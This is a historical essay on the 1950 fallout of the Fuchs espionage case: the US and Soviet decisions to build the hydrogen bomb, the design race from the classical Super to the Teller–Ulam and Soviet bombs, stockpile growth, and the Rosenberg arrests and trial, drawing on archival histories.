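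McMahon also said that Fuchs had not come under suspicion until late December, when the United States sent information to the British. That date was about three months too late. Hoover may have been vague to protect the decrypts, or McMahon may have misunderstood him. The public and probably most of the committee did not know that both governments had suspected Fuchs throughout the hydrogen bomb debate.

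The Otago Daily Times' *Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) reprinted part of a *Newsweek* article on the change in mood. According to *Newsweek*, most Americans had taken Truman's January announcement to mean a faster arms race in which the United States still had "a secure lead and time to manoeuvre", and the arrest had "shattered all such illusions". Some members of Congress, it reported, had begun to speculate about preventive war, with an ultimatum to Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy or face the consequences. *Newsweek* named none of them, and because the article covered both the hydrogen bomb and the arrest, the talk of war cannot be attributed to the spy case alone.

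Other people wanted to negotiate, and the Federation of American Scientists' *The H-Bomb Crisis* (1950), a newsletter dated February 14, collected their proposals. On February 2, the day before the arrest became public, McMahon asked the Senate to set aside $50 billion over five years, two-thirds of the arms budget, for a worldwide program of peaceful development if other countries joined in. On February 6 Senator Millard Tydings, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, called for a world disarmament conference. Truman told reporters on February 9 that he saw no need for a new approach to the Soviet Union or a commission to review policy, and that there was no use getting steamed up.

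Twelve physicists, including Bethe, urged the government on February 4 to promise never to use the hydrogen bomb first. They complained that public talk about the bomb had given Russia, "through indiscretion, the most valuable hint", which was that American experts thought the weapon possible. A Soviet scientist reading American newspapers that week could have learned from the January announcement that Washington was taking the weapon seriously, but nothing useful from Fuchs's arrest.

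### From the worst-case estimate to the March decision

The January directive had left open how fast to work and whether to prepare for production. Robert LeBaron, Louis Johnson's deputy for atomic energy, also chaired the Military Liaison Committee, through which the armed services dealt with the AEC. On February 2 he told the commissioners that they should produce more tritium than the tests required, so that the country could assemble a weapon at once if the tests succeeded.

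The commissioners had learned about Fuchs that morning, but LeBaron did not use the news as an argument, according to Hewlett and Duncan's account of the meeting. The AEC was already moving in the same direction. On February 10 its acting chairman, Sumner Pike, told the Joint Committee that the commission planned to produce more than the tests needed, which went slightly beyond Truman's order. General McCormack called the program vigorous but "somewhat short of flat out".

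LeBaron then asked two generals, Kenneth Nichols and Herbert Loper, what Fuchs's treason meant for Soviet weapons. In a memorandum of February 16, Loper estimated the most that the Soviet Union could have achieved. He reasoned that if the Soviets had started early and made full use of what Fuchs knew, their stockpile and production might already equal or exceed America's, and they might even be producing hydrogen bombs.

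This was far from the truth. The Soviets had exploded their only plutonium core six months earlier, and they had no hydrogen bomb in production. Loper had worked out an upper limit on Soviet capability from new evidence about what Fuchs could have told them, without any new observations of Soviet mines, reactors or plants. Earlier American forecasts had hardly allowed for spies, but Loper went to the other extreme by assuming that the Soviets could have turned information into weapons without much delay. His method was defensible for worst-case planning, provided that readers didn't treat the result as a forecast.

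LeBaron took the analysis to Louis Johnson, who sent it to the White House. On February 24 Johnson, backed by the Joint Chiefs, asked Truman for an "all-out program" to develop the hydrogen bomb and said anything less would endanger the country.

LeBaron's committee was visiting Los Alamos at the time. The day before, the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, had told the committee that he would put his greatest effort into the hydrogen bomb, but that the people who started on the fission bomb in 1940 had been more certain of success. Bradbury hoped to test some of the principles in the spring of 1951 and could not say when there would be a weapon. LeBaron was satisfied with the laboratory's plans but still had doubts about the AEC's preparations for production.

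Truman sent Johnson's request to the Special Committee, where Henry Smyth now represented the AEC because Lilienthal had left. When the Special Committee's staff met on March 1, Smyth said the AEC was already working as fast as it could on production, and he knew of no recent intelligence that justified reconsidering the program's size. He added that nobody at the AEC or on LeBaron's committee had suggested a way to speed it up. But he wanted the Special Committee to settle whether the AEC was responsible for preparing to produce tritium for a stockpile.

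The committee reported on March 9, and Truman secretly approved the report on March 10. He gave the program greater urgency, told the AEC to prepare to produce thermonuclear materials in quantity, and authorized a test of the principles. The AEC and the Defense Department were to work out how large the production effort should be and how much it would reduce the production of fission bombs. The committee also told Truman that the essential tests could not be held sooner and might fail. The decision was easier because the new plants could make material for fission bombs if the tests failed.

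### How much the decision owed to Fuchs

Hirsch and Mathews write that the revelations about Fuchs "definitely influenced" the March decision, and they quote Teller, who thought so too. The documents support their view of the request that started the process. LeBaron commissioned the estimate because of Fuchs, and Johnson sent it to the White House before asking for the all-out program.

The Fuchs case mattered much less in the later stages. A month after the arrest, Smyth told the committee's staff that no new intelligence called for a change. Hewlett and Duncan's summary of the March 9 report covers urgency, tests, tritium and production without mentioning Fuchs. By then the committee was mainly deciding how to carry out a program that Truman had already announced.

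Supporters of that program had wanted it before they knew about Fuchs. In November 1949 the Joint Chiefs of Staff called a Soviet monopoly of the weapon intolerable. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee returned from Berkeley and Los Alamos that autumn wanting an immediate program "at highest priority", as the AEC's commissioners told Truman in a letter printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On January 31 Johnson removed the clause that would have delayed production. The AEC would have needed instructions about tritium fairly soon in any case, because every reactor it used for tritium made less plutonium.

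Without the Fuchs case, Truman would therefore probably have approved much the same program later in 1950. The case seems to have brought the decision forward, perhaps by some months, and made it harder to argue for a slower pace. This judgment could be wrong if, without the case, the discouraging calculations that Los Alamos produced that spring would have reached Truman before the request did.

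The effects of the theft are distinct from the effects of its disclosure. Loper's estimate depended on what Fuchs had known and confessed, which the government would have learned even if the British had kept the arrest secret from the public. Publicity may have made Johnson's request harder to refuse, but the public did not demand the particular step that Truman took in March. Most people thought he had already ordered the bomb built in January.

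About two years later, Acting Secretary of Defense Foster still took the worst-case view, writing that the United States could only assume that the Russians "may be as far along as we are".

The March decision changed reactor work within weeks. On March 17 the AEC told General Electric that it was indefinitely postponing a reactor meant to generate electricity while breeding its own fuel, and about half the staff of the company's laboratory went to work on problems at Hanford. On May 25 Pike and Johnson recommended two new heavy-water reactors that could make either tritium or plutonium. Truman approved them on June 8, and the AEC asked DuPont to build them. But Los Alamos still had no workable design for a thermonuclear weapon. Its *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) concluded that in August it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible or economically sensible.

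### The talks with Britain and Canada

The disclosure did more immediate damage to American relations with Britain. Since September 1949, American, British and Canadian officials had been negotiating a much fuller exchange of atomic information than the 1946 law and a narrow 1948 agreement allowed. The Americans wanted most production in North America, while the British wanted their own bombs. A full agreement would have required Congress to change the law.

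The arrest halted these talks. British officials had vouched for Fuchs when he joined the American project, and few people in Washington wanted to ask Congress to share more secrets with Britain that spring. The talks might have failed anyway, because the Joint Committee and the Pentagon had doubts about sharing and the two governments disagreed about where to make bombs. Full cooperation on weapons did not resume until Congress amended the law in 1958.

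Louis Johnson wanted to go further, and on March 13 he proposed that the United States buy uranium directly from South Africa. The United States, Britain and Canada had been about to draw up a joint contract through the agency they used to buy ore. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Fuchs's treachery deeply disturbed Johnson, who took it as a warning that the United States should rely on itself as far as possible. The AEC's commissioners objected that buying directly would disrupt the negotiations and threaten ties with both allies, and Acheson disliked the idea too. On April 25 Johnson agreed to let the joint negotiations continue while the government reviewed its relations with Britain and Canada. The three countries reached an agreement with South Africa that November.

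This is the clearest case in these months in which an official changed his position because of Fuchs, and his colleagues stopped him. The countries kept buying uranium together because they all needed the ore. Even Teller, who wanted the hydrogen bomb more than almost anyone, told the Joint Committee on March 3 that he would not rule out working with the British again, despite Fuchs, and could think of several whose help he would welcome.

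### NSC-68, Korea and the money

The policy review that Truman had ordered on January 31 continued through February and March under Paul Nitze of the State Department. The resulting paper, NSC-68, is dated April 7, though some people use April 14, the date on its cover page, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Nitze's group called for a massive political, economic and military build-up against the Soviet Union, including tactical nuclear weapons and continued work on the hydrogen bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *National Security Council Paper 68 (NSC-68)*.

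Truman had ordered the review before Fuchs was arrested, so the spy case did not prompt it. The Soviet test was enough to justify it. The news about Fuchs broke while the group was writing and can only have made its warnings more persuasive.

NSC-68 gave advocates of rearmament an argument that covered the army, navy and air force as well as atomic weapons. It contained no cost estimate, though Nitze privately had in mind about $40 billion a year, roughly three times current military spending. Truman did not approve the paper that spring, and asked for more information about the programs and their cost. He had long wanted to hold down military spending, and in May he told reporters that the next defense budget would be smaller than the current one. By then he had known about the Soviet bomb for almost eight months and about Fuchs for three, and neither had led him to raise the military budget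 as a whole.

Some people in Congress were already dissatisfied. In March McMahon asked Johnson and the Joint Chiefs whether the country was devoting enough to atomic energy. Johnson answered on May 5 that nobody could be certain, partly because there was no way to find out what the Russians were doing. On June 22 McMahon read aloud from a report by his staff director, William Borden, who argued that the two heavy-water reactors would add nothing to American strength in 1952 and 1953, the years most often named in intelligence estimates as the most dangerous. Borden wanted more Hanford-type reactors because they would be ready sooner.

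North Korea invaded South Korea three days later. Truman ordered air and naval units into action, and American troops were fighting there by July 5. He immediately needed men and equipment for the war, which also convinced many people in Washington that the Soviet Union was willing to use armed force through its allies. In early September, defense officials discussed the forces and budgets that NSC-68 would require, and Truman adopted its conclusions as policy at the end of the month. In January he had asked for about $13.5 billion for defense in the fiscal year starting that July. By the end of that year Congress had provided about $48 billion.

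In October Truman also approved another expansion of the AEC's plants, including a new gaseous diffusion plant at Paducah, Kentucky. The main parts of the build-up he had approved before the war were the all-out hydrogen bomb program and its first two reactors.

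## The American and Soviet hydrogen bombs, 1950 to 1955

When Truman approved the all-out program in March 1950, Los Alamos had only one design to pursue, the classical Super. Within months, its calculations showed that this design would almost certainly fail.

### Why the classical Super failed

In the classical Super, a fission bomb had to ignite part of a cylinder of liquid deuterium, with tritium added to make ignition easier, and the burning then had to spread through the rest.

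Stanislaw Ulam and his assistant Cornelius Everett worked on ignition separately from the laboratory's main theoretical group, and found that the bomb would need far more tritium than Teller's group had assumed. Hans Bethe called the amount "spectacular" in a secret history of the program, written in May 1952, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained decades later under the Freedom of Information Act. The amount made the economics of the weapon look very doubtful, because producing each kilogram of tritium meant forgoing about 70 kilograms of plutonium. A Super that used three kilograms of tritium would have taken the place of at least three dozen fission bombs.

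Ulam and Enrico Fermi then assumed that somebody had solved the ignition problem and asked whether the burning would spread. The reaction goes out if the hot deuterium loses energy to its surroundings faster than fusion supplies it. The outcome depends on the cross section, a measure of how likely two nuclei are to fuse when they meet. Fermi and Ulam concluded that the reaction might do better if the cross sections were two or three times larger than the measured values. The next year the physicist James Tuck measured them again and got even lower values. A much later computer calculation suggests that the burning might just have sustained itself, but it doesn't show how to ignite the fuel.

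Bethe wrote that the work of 1950 had shown "every important point" of the 1946 program to be wrong. He later said that Ulam and Fermi could have done their calculations earlier, because the data were available. Richard Garwin, who designed the experiment behind Tuck's measurements, said the measurements could also have been made earlier. Some months of work in 1949 might therefore have shown Truman that the only known design was poor. He might still have ordered the work to continue, since his main reason was fear of a Soviet hydrogen bomb. But the General Advisory Committee, which opposed the program, would have had trouble defending its own estimate of a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

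### The idea of 1951

Ulam found a solution in January 1951 while he was trying to make fission bombs more efficient. He proposed using the explosion of one fission bomb to compress a second, separate component, and realized that this could work for fusion fuel too. Teller suggested using the bomb's radiation instead of its shock wave, and the two men described both methods in a joint report on March 9. The Teller–Ulam design uses radiation to compress the fusion fuel. Dense fuel loses energy more slowly, so the reaction can continue without large amounts of tritium.

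The government kept even this outline secret until September 1980. By then it had tried and failed to stop an American magazine from publishing an article on the subject by the journalist Howard Morland (De Geer, 1991, *The Radioactive Signature of the Hydrogen Bomb*).

Bethe thought the discovery came about through "a series of accidents". One was a design choice for George, a test planned for the spring of 1951, in which a large fission bomb was to ignite a small amount of deuterium and tritium. Everyone expected the test to work, and one physicist compared it to lighting a match with a blast furnace. The designers had considered three ways of getting energy from the bomb to the fuel and happened to choose radiation. Teller built on that choice when he modified Ulam's idea.

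Bethe thought the calculations of 1950 would have led nearly any scientist to abandon the hydrogen bomb. Los Alamos continued its work and kept the George test on its schedule. In *Milestones in the History of Hydrogen Bomb Construction in the Soviet Union* (1997), the Russian weapons physicist German Goncharov regards this as a turning point. The paper is a fuller version of his history of both programs, which appeared in *Physics Today* in 1996.

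Truman's orders of January and March probably did much to keep the work going, because a laboratory the president had ordered to pursue the weapon could hardly drop it after a few months. To that extent the Soviet bomb, and to a smaller degree the Fuchs case, helped the United States get the hydrogen bomb sooner. However, Ulam's half of the idea came from work on fission bombs, which would have continued anyway.

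### What Fuchs told Moscow about the hydrogen bomb

Bethe wrote his history partly to correct what he called a widespread impression that the Soviets could have developed a usable hydrogen bomb directly from what Fuchs knew in 1946. He told Gordon Dean, the AEC chairman, that a Soviet program based on that information must have failed, as the American one had. If the Soviets had followed it, he said, Americans could "only be happy", because the Soviets would have wasted a great deal of effort.

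Teller disagreed and, according to Holloway, argued that modifying the early ideas could well have led to a working design. He also feared that Fuchs had passed on the principle of radiation implosion, which is the use of a fission bomb's radiation to compress something else. Scientists had discussed the principle at a 1946 conference at Los Alamos that Fuchs attended. Fuchs told the FBI that he had not passed it on.

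Neither Bethe nor Teller knew what Fuchs had handed over. Goncharov did, because he had access to the Russian Presidential Archive, which was closed to foreign historians. He had also worked in the Soviet program since the 1950s and helped design its first true hydrogen bomb, so he is more reliable on dates and documents than on whose scientists were more original.

According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Soviet intelligence obtained an outline of the classical Super in 1945. That October, the *Times* of London reported a physicist's claim that it was now possible to build a bomb a hundred times as powerful as those dropped on Japan. Beria had an agent ask the Danish physicist Niels Bohr about it, and Bohr said he did not believe in such a bomb. The Soviets concentrated on the fission bomb, and from 1946 a small group under Yakov Zeldovich studied fusion on paper.

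Fuchs met a Soviet intelligence officer, Alexander Feklisov, in London in September 1947. Feklisov asked him ten questions, the first about the superbomb. At their second meeting, on March 13, 1948, Fuchs gave him a detailed account of the classical Super with a new method of ignition that used radiation implosion. Fuchs had worked out the method with John von Neumann in 1946, and the two had applied for a patent. The papers he handed over contained evidence that the ignition stage might work, but only assumed that the burning would spread through the rest of the deuterium.

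Stalin, Beria and Molotov received a Russian translation on April 20. They read it as evidence that the United States might be making major advances. Three days later Beria told his scientific managers to analyze the material and propose what to do. On June 10 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, ordered an official study of the hydrogen bomb. It gave the Physics Institute of the Academy of Sciences 48 hours to set up a group under the theorist Igor Tamm. The order also assigned a separate room to Andrei Sakharov, one of the group's younger members.

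In 1948, very few Americans were working on the hydrogen bomb, and the US government had not decided to build one. But Soviet leaders inferred from a well-developed set of stolen papers that the American effort was serious. They drew this inference in secret, nearly two years before the public learned about Fuchs, so it was an effect of the theft alone.

The papers had a large organizational effect but were of little use as a design. Of the theorists, only Zeldovich had permission to see the 1948 material. He and his colleagues liked the idea of a small intermediate charge but thought ordinary shock could compress and ignite it. They made Fuchs's more complicated radiation scheme a backup and never analyzed it. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, concludes that this is why the Soviets did not find the Teller–Ulam design before the Americans did. They worked on their version of the classical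 Super, which they called the Tube, until the end of 1953.

Bethe was therefore right that Fuchs's information led to a dead end, but he underestimated what Fuchs had given away and was wrong to think that the United States could be glad of it. Tamm's group, which the government had set up to check calculations for the dead-end design, soon thought of another. In the autumn of 1948 Sakharov proposed alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel, which his colleagues called the Sloika, or Layer Cake. Teller had had a similar idea in 1946, but Sakharov reached it independently. A few months later his colleague Vitaly Ginzburg suggested using a solid lithium compound as the fuel.

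Ginzburg did not yet know how readily deuterium fuses with tritium. The figures were in the stolen papers, and Khariton asked Beria in March 1949 to let Tamm see them. Beria's officials refused to show intelligence documents to "extra" people but agreed to send the numbers without naming the source. Tamm received them on April 27, and they turned out to favor Ginzburg's fuel strongly. The American journal *Physical Review* had published similar data twelve days earlier, so in this case Soviet secrecy had removed nearly all the advantage of having a spy.

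### Moscow's response to Truman's announcement

By the middle of 1949 Soviet scientists had drafted recommendations for hydrogen bomb research. Their 1948 orders were only to test whether such a weapon was feasible. Goncharov writes that the leadership put off any decision to build one until Truman's announcement of January 31, 1950.

Within four days the Soviet Special Committee, the body under Beria that ran the atomic project, was discussing how to speed up the work. On February 26 the Council of Ministers ordered the development of both the Layer Cake and the Tube, with the Layer Cake first. The target was a bomb that had the force of a million tons of TNT (one megaton) and weighed no more than five tons. The Council wanted to test a smaller model in June 1952 and the full-scale weapon in 1954. A second decree that day organized tritium production.

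The Soviet government ordered the weapon built twelve days before Truman secretly approved the all-out American program. The Soviet leaders were reacting to Truman's public statement in January, in which he said only that work would "continue", and Truman did not know about their decree. Ten days before the decree, General Loper had warned that the Soviets might already be producing hydrogen bombs. Each side was responding to the other's program and overestimated how far it had advanced.

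The news of Fuchs's arrest broke on February 3, in the same few days, so the dates alone don't rule out that it also influenced Moscow. But Goncharov connects the decrees only with Truman's announcement, and Soviet leaders learned nothing new about American weapons from the arrest. At most, it may have made them less protective of the stolen papers. At the end of March, Beria had the 1948 material sent to the Academy of Sciences for Tamm to read, which his officials had refused to do a year earlier. With Fuchs in prison, there was no longer a source to protect, but the new decrees alone could explain Beria's decision.

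If Truman had kept his January decision secret, the Soviets would probably have waited a while longer to make theirs. They had a promising design of their own and a strong group of physicists who wanted to build it, so they were likely to decide before long, but Truman's announcement seems to have determined when. His advisers had expected the public statement to calm Americans and had thought much less about how the Kremlin would read it.

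### The tests

By 1951 the Soviet managers knew that they could not test a model the following year, and in December the government postponed the test to March 1953. Los Alamos decided in September 1951 to test the Teller–Ulam design on November 1, 1952. Teller wanted a date four to six months earlier, which Bethe considered impossible.

| Date | Test | Country | Yield | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
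| November 1, 1952 | Mike | United States | 10.4 megatons | Teller–Ulam, with liquid deuterium; not a usable weapon |
| August 12, 1953 | RDS-6s, or Joe-4 | Soviet Union | About 0.4 megatons | Layer Cake, small enough to deliver |
| March 1, 1954 | Bravo | United States | About 15 megatons | Teller–Ulam, with solid fuel |
| November 22, 1955 | RDS-37 | Soviet Union | About 1.6 megatons | Soviet equivalent of Teller–Ulam, dropped from an aircraft |

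Mike was about 500 times as powerful as the first Soviet fission bomb. A month later, Beria wrote to Kurchatov that the Americans seemed to have tested a device "of this type", meaning the Layer Cake, and that everyone had to make every effort to finish the Soviet one. He knew something large had happened but not that the Americans had found a different principle.

On August 8, 1953, Georgy Malenkov, the Soviet premier after Stalin's death, announced that the United States no longer had a monopoly on the hydrogen bomb. The Nuclear Museum notes that the Soviets tested the Layer Cake four days later. Its designers had predicted a yield of 200 to 400 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), and the actual yield was about 400. American scientists collected debris from the test, and a committee under Bethe concluded that the Layer Cake was not a true hydrogen bomb. The United States had already tested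 King, a pure fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, in November 1952. The Soviets had developed a similar fission bomb as a backup but never tested it.

Unlike Mike, the Layer Cake was nevertheless a deliverable weapon. It also left the Soviet Union with industrial production of the lithium fuel and tested methods of calculation. But the design could not be made much more powerful. After the test Sakharov rashly promised a more powerful version, and in November 1953 the government ordered it by decree. The theorists soon saw that it had little future, but because of the decree they had to keep working on it for months.

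In January 1954 Zeldovich and Sakharov sketched a bomb in which one explosion would compress separate fusion fuel. They expected hot gases to do the compressing and overlooked the radiation. Neither they nor their colleagues had much faith in the scheme. In mid-February the chairman of the Joint Committee, Representative Sterling Cole, publicly described the enormous destruction Mike had caused. Two weeks later the United States tested Bravo, which exploded with more than twice the force its designers had expected and spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat far from the test site. The contamination made the size of the American bombs impossible to hide.

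Goncharov says that Bravo finally convinced the Soviet designers that an efficient large bomb existed. They had just given up the Tube and knew the limits of the Layer Cake, so they concluded that the Americans must be using two stages. In March and April 1954 they realized that radiation could compress the second stage. Few records show who thought of it first, because the work moved too fast for anyone to write reports. They tested the resulting bomb on November 22, 1955, after cutting its yield by about half to reduce the danger to people living nearby.

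Both countries took about 20 months to get from the idea to a full test. The United States had the idea three years earlier, which explains nearly all of the gap between Mike and RDS-37. The Soviet fission bomb, built from a stolen design, had come four years after the American one. The Soviet hydrogen bomb came only three years after Mike even though, as far as the archives show, nobody had stolen the design that worked. By the 1950s the Soviets had reactors, a weapons laboratory and several groups of experienced theorists, all of which they had lacked in 1945.

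Goncharov goes further and argues that the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States by 1955 and was ahead in some respects. It had dropped a hydrogen bomb from an aircraft six months before the United States did, and its designers had predicted their bombs' yields more accurately than the Americans had. These are fair points about the test programs, but they don't show that the two arsenals were equal, because the Americans already had far more weapons.

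### Did Mike's fallout give the design away?

Before the Mike test, some Americans worried that it would help the Soviets. Vannevar Bush, who had chaired the panel on Joe-1, reasoned that if the United States could learn from Soviet debris how a bomb was made, the Soviets could learn the same from American debris. Oppenheimer and other advisers to the State Department thought the Soviets would "get a lot of information out of it".

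Hirsch and Mathews turned this worry into a historical argument. An atom of uranium inside a hydrogen bomb can absorb many neutrons in an instant and become a much heavier element. American scientists discovered two new elements, einsteinium and fermium, in Mike's debris. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that a competent group could infer from such traces that the fuel had been strongly compressed, which he called the "key to the whole business". He thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to study the fallout and build their own bomb. British scientists had told him in 1960 that they learned the secret this way, from Soviet debris the Americans had given them. Hirsch and Mathews said they did not know whether the Soviets had done the same.

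De Geer, who analyzed fallout for the Swedish defense research establishment, doubted that evidence of compression was enough to reveal the design. His Swedish colleagues had worked out for themselves that fusion fuel had to be highly compressed, but this had not led them to radiation implosion. The evidence of compression in Mike had also been in scientific journals since 1955, yet the design stayed a mystery to outsiders for more than twenty years. He thought an analyst would also need evidence that the fission bomb was separate from the fusion fuel. He found such evidence in debris from a 1976 Chinese test, in the amount of the fission bomb's own plutonium that had survived. He still believed that fallout had spread the secret, but through evidence of this separation, which would have required measurements within the first few weeks after a test.

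Soviet documents make either route unlikely for Mike. In the top secret report *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands*, Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues (1955) wrote that the Soviet Union made its first comprehensive study of fallout between March and June 1954. Soviet scientists had collected debris from Mike over their own territory only in March 1953, four months after the explosion, and the sample was very weak. Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that he and a colleague had collected fresh snow soon after Mike, hoping to find traces, but that a chemist absentmindedly poured the concentrate down the drain.

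The Soviets learned little about the design even from the much larger effort of 1954. Aircraft carrying filters flew 390,000 kilometers over the Soviet Union and China and found far less radioactivity than expected. Kurchatov and colleagues established that Bravo and two later American tests were thermonuclear, but they could not use plutonium as a clue because the air still contained plutonium from older explosions. They judged all three bombs similar to the one the Soviets had tested in August 1953, a Layer Cake. If the designers had relied on this analysis, it would have led them back to the Layer Cake, which they were about to abandon.

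The report dates from February 1955, though some results may have reached the weapons laboratory informally the previous spring, while the theorists were still searching. But Holloway agrees with Goncharov that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike's debris. Bethe's three years do not fit either, because the Soviet designers had not found the principle in the first sixteen months after Mike.

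York's version of the argument holds up better. De Geer quotes him as writing that the Soviets had "the powerful stimulus of knowing" from Mike that a much better design existed. Goncharov gives more of the credit to Bravo than to Mike, but the mechanism is the same. The Soviets learned from the tests that a very large bomb was possible, which was enough to make able physicists look again at ideas they had half abandoned. Keeping the design secret could not have hidden a 15-megaton explosion.

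### Did the race speed up, and could the United States have waited?

Stockpile size is one measure of how fast the two countries were arming. The American figures below are declassified government totals. The Soviet ones are estimates by the nuclear analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
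| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |

The early Soviet figures may overstate how many weapons bombers could have used, since the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951.

The American stockpile grew fourteenfold in six years, but the timing suggests that Joe-1 and Fuchs did not drive the growth in the first half of that period. A reactor or an enrichment plant took three years or more to build and bring into full use, and the first of the heavy-water reactors that Truman approved in June 1950 did not start up until the end of 1953. The bombs added by 1952 therefore came mostly from plants that already existed or that the military had been requesting before the Soviet test, and from designs that used less material per bomb. The decisions that followed the revelations and the Korean War mainly affected the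 later figures, and the war did far more than Fuchs to get them funded.

The growth of the Soviet arsenal depended on plants that Stalin had ordered in 1945 and 1946, and it would have happened whatever Americans learned about spies. The American lead shrank from about 60 to 1 in 1950 to 12 to 1 in 1955, although the absolute gap widened every year.

Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, used this lead to argue that the United States could have safely followed the General Advisory Committee's 1949 advice. If it had kept improving its fission bombs and waited for proof of a Soviet hydrogen bomb project, the proof would have come with the Soviet test of August 1953. York thought that even in a bad case the United States could then have built its own hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviets or soon after, and that its fission bombs would have been an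 adequate deterrent in the meantime.

The dates of the real program partly support this. Thirty-three months passed between the January decision and Mike. An American program that started in August 1953 and took as long would have reached the same point in May 1956, six months after RDS-37. By then the United States would have had more than 2,000 fission bombs, some as powerful as King. York also thought it very probable that the Soviets would have been much slower without American tests to prompt them, and Goncharov's account of Bravo supports him.

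York makes a strong case that the policy would have been militarily safe, but it has two weak points. It depends on luck, because a second attempt might not have produced Ulam's and Teller's idea as quickly. York also says little about whether a president could have held to the policy. In August 1953 Malenkov would have been announcing a Soviet hydrogen bomb to a country that had none and had publicly or privately decided against one. Few Americans would have taken comfort from the Layer Cake's modest yield, even if Bethe's committee had explained it.

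In 1952, shortly before the Mike test, Bush urged Acheson to postpone it and first try for an agreement with the Soviet Union to make no more tests. Such an agreement would have been, in his words, "self-policing", since each side could detect a violation at once. Fermi and Rabi had reasoned the same way in 1949, and the argument was stronger by 1952 because air sampling had improved and the explosion to be detected would have been enormous. A ban then would also have come before the Soviets understood radiation implosion. The American government never proposed a ban to Moscow and held the test on schedule, three days before a presidential election. Bush said in 1954 that those who had pushed the test through without trying for an agreement had "a great deal to answer for".

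Sakharov, who later became the best-known dissident in the Soviet Union, did not think American restraint would have worked while Stalin lived. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and Beria already understood what the new weapon could do and that nothing would have made them give it up. In his view, they would have seen an American renunciation as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have tried to exploit it.

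Sakharov knew the men and the system, but he was a junior theorist in 1949 and did not take part in their decisions. Goncharov's documents partly confirm his view. The Soviet leaders were studying the weapon before Truman's announcement and had no evident moral doubts about it. But they were in no hurry to build it until then, and they pushed hardest after each piece of news about the American program: the papers from Fuchs, the announcement, and the Mike and Bravo tests. American restraint would probably not have persuaded Stalin to renounce the hydrogen bomb, but it might well have delayed the first Soviet test by a year or more. Stalin died in March 1953, five months before that test, so a delay would have given his successors time to consider a proposal like Bush's before either country had tested a hydrogen bomb.

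## The Rosenberg case and domestic security politics, 1950 to 1954

Klaus Fuchs knew his American courier only as Raymond, though they had met in New York, Boston and New Mexico. The FBI began looking for Raymond in February 1950, and within six months the search had led to Julius Rosenberg, a New York engineer, and his wife Ethel. Their trial became most Americans' account of how the Soviet Union got the bomb, although the court heard little about the spies who had helped the Soviet bomb program most.

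### From Raymond to the Rosenbergs

In May the FBI identified Raymond as Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist whom it had already questioned in 1947 in another espionage case. *The Brother* (Ehrman, 2002), a review in the CIA's journal of a book about David Greenglass, describes the confessions that followed. Gold confessed and said he had met a soldier in Albuquerque in June 1945 and paid him $500 for a sketch and several pages of notes. On the morning of June 15, 1950, he identified the soldier from a photograph as Greenglass, the former machinist at Los Alamos. Greenglass confessed within hours. He said that his wife, Ruth, had visited him in November 1944 and passed on his brother-in-law Julius Rosenberg's invitation to spy.

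Rosenberg was a Communist who had worked as a civilian engineer for the Army Signal Corps until 1945, when the Army dismissed him for concealing his party membership. The FBI questioned him on June 16 and watched him for a month while it waited for more details from Greenglass. It arrested him on July 17, but he would not talk.

Two days later FBI director J. Edgar Hoover suggested to the Attorney General that proceeding against Ethel, Greenglass's sister, "might serve as a lever". Kobrick (2013) quotes the memorandum in *The Rosenberg Trial*, a history written for the Federal Judicial Center. Agents arrested her on August 11, immediately after she testified before a grand jury. Myles Lane, one of the prosecutors, told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that convicting her would help to "break" her husband.

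The engineers Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, both friends of Julius, escaped. Barr vanished from his apartment in Paris, and Sarant crossed into Mexico on August 9. Both later helped build the Soviet electronics industry. Morton Sobell, a radar engineer who had studied with Julius, also went to Mexico, but the police there seized him and drove him to the American border. He stood trial with the Rosenbergs.

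### The trial

The prosecutors charged all three with conspiracy to commit espionage under the Espionage Act of 1917. They had to prove that the defendants shared a plan to pass defense information to a foreign country and that at least one conspirator had acted on it, but not that any secret had reached Moscow. The broad charge let them include Sobell, who had no connection with the bomb. The act also allowed the death penalty for spying in wartime, even when the spy was helping an ally.

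The trial opened in New York on March 6, 1951, before Judge Irving Kaufman. Only the Greenglasses directly linked the Rosenbergs to atomic espionage. David testified that in January 1945 he had given Julius sketches of the molds for explosive lenses, and that Julius had then given Ruth half of a torn Jell-O box and told her that a courier would identify himself with the other half. Gold confirmed that he had gone to the Greenglasses' home that June and used the password "I come from Julius". David said that in September 1945 he had given Julius notes and sketches of the bomb itself, and both Greenglasses testified that Ethel had typed the notes.

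The Rosenbergs denied everything and refused to say whether they were Communists. Ehrman thinks this made jurors wonder what Julius was hiding. The prosecution also used publicity outside the courtroom. On the evening of Ruth Greenglass's testimony, officers arrested William Perl, a physics instructor, for falsely denying that he knew Julius or Sobell. The chief prosecutor, Irving Saypol, told reporters that Perl had been due to support the Greenglasses' testimony. The appeals court later called Saypol's conduct "highly reprehensible" but refused a new trial, partly because the defense had not asked for a mistrial at the time.

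The prosecutors needed Greenglass to describe in court what he had stolen, so the AEC declassified the basic idea of implosion. The government had kept that idea out of the Smyth Report in 1945 and the Pennsylvania physicists' book in 1948. Moscow already had the design, so the disclosure could help only countries other than the Soviet Union.

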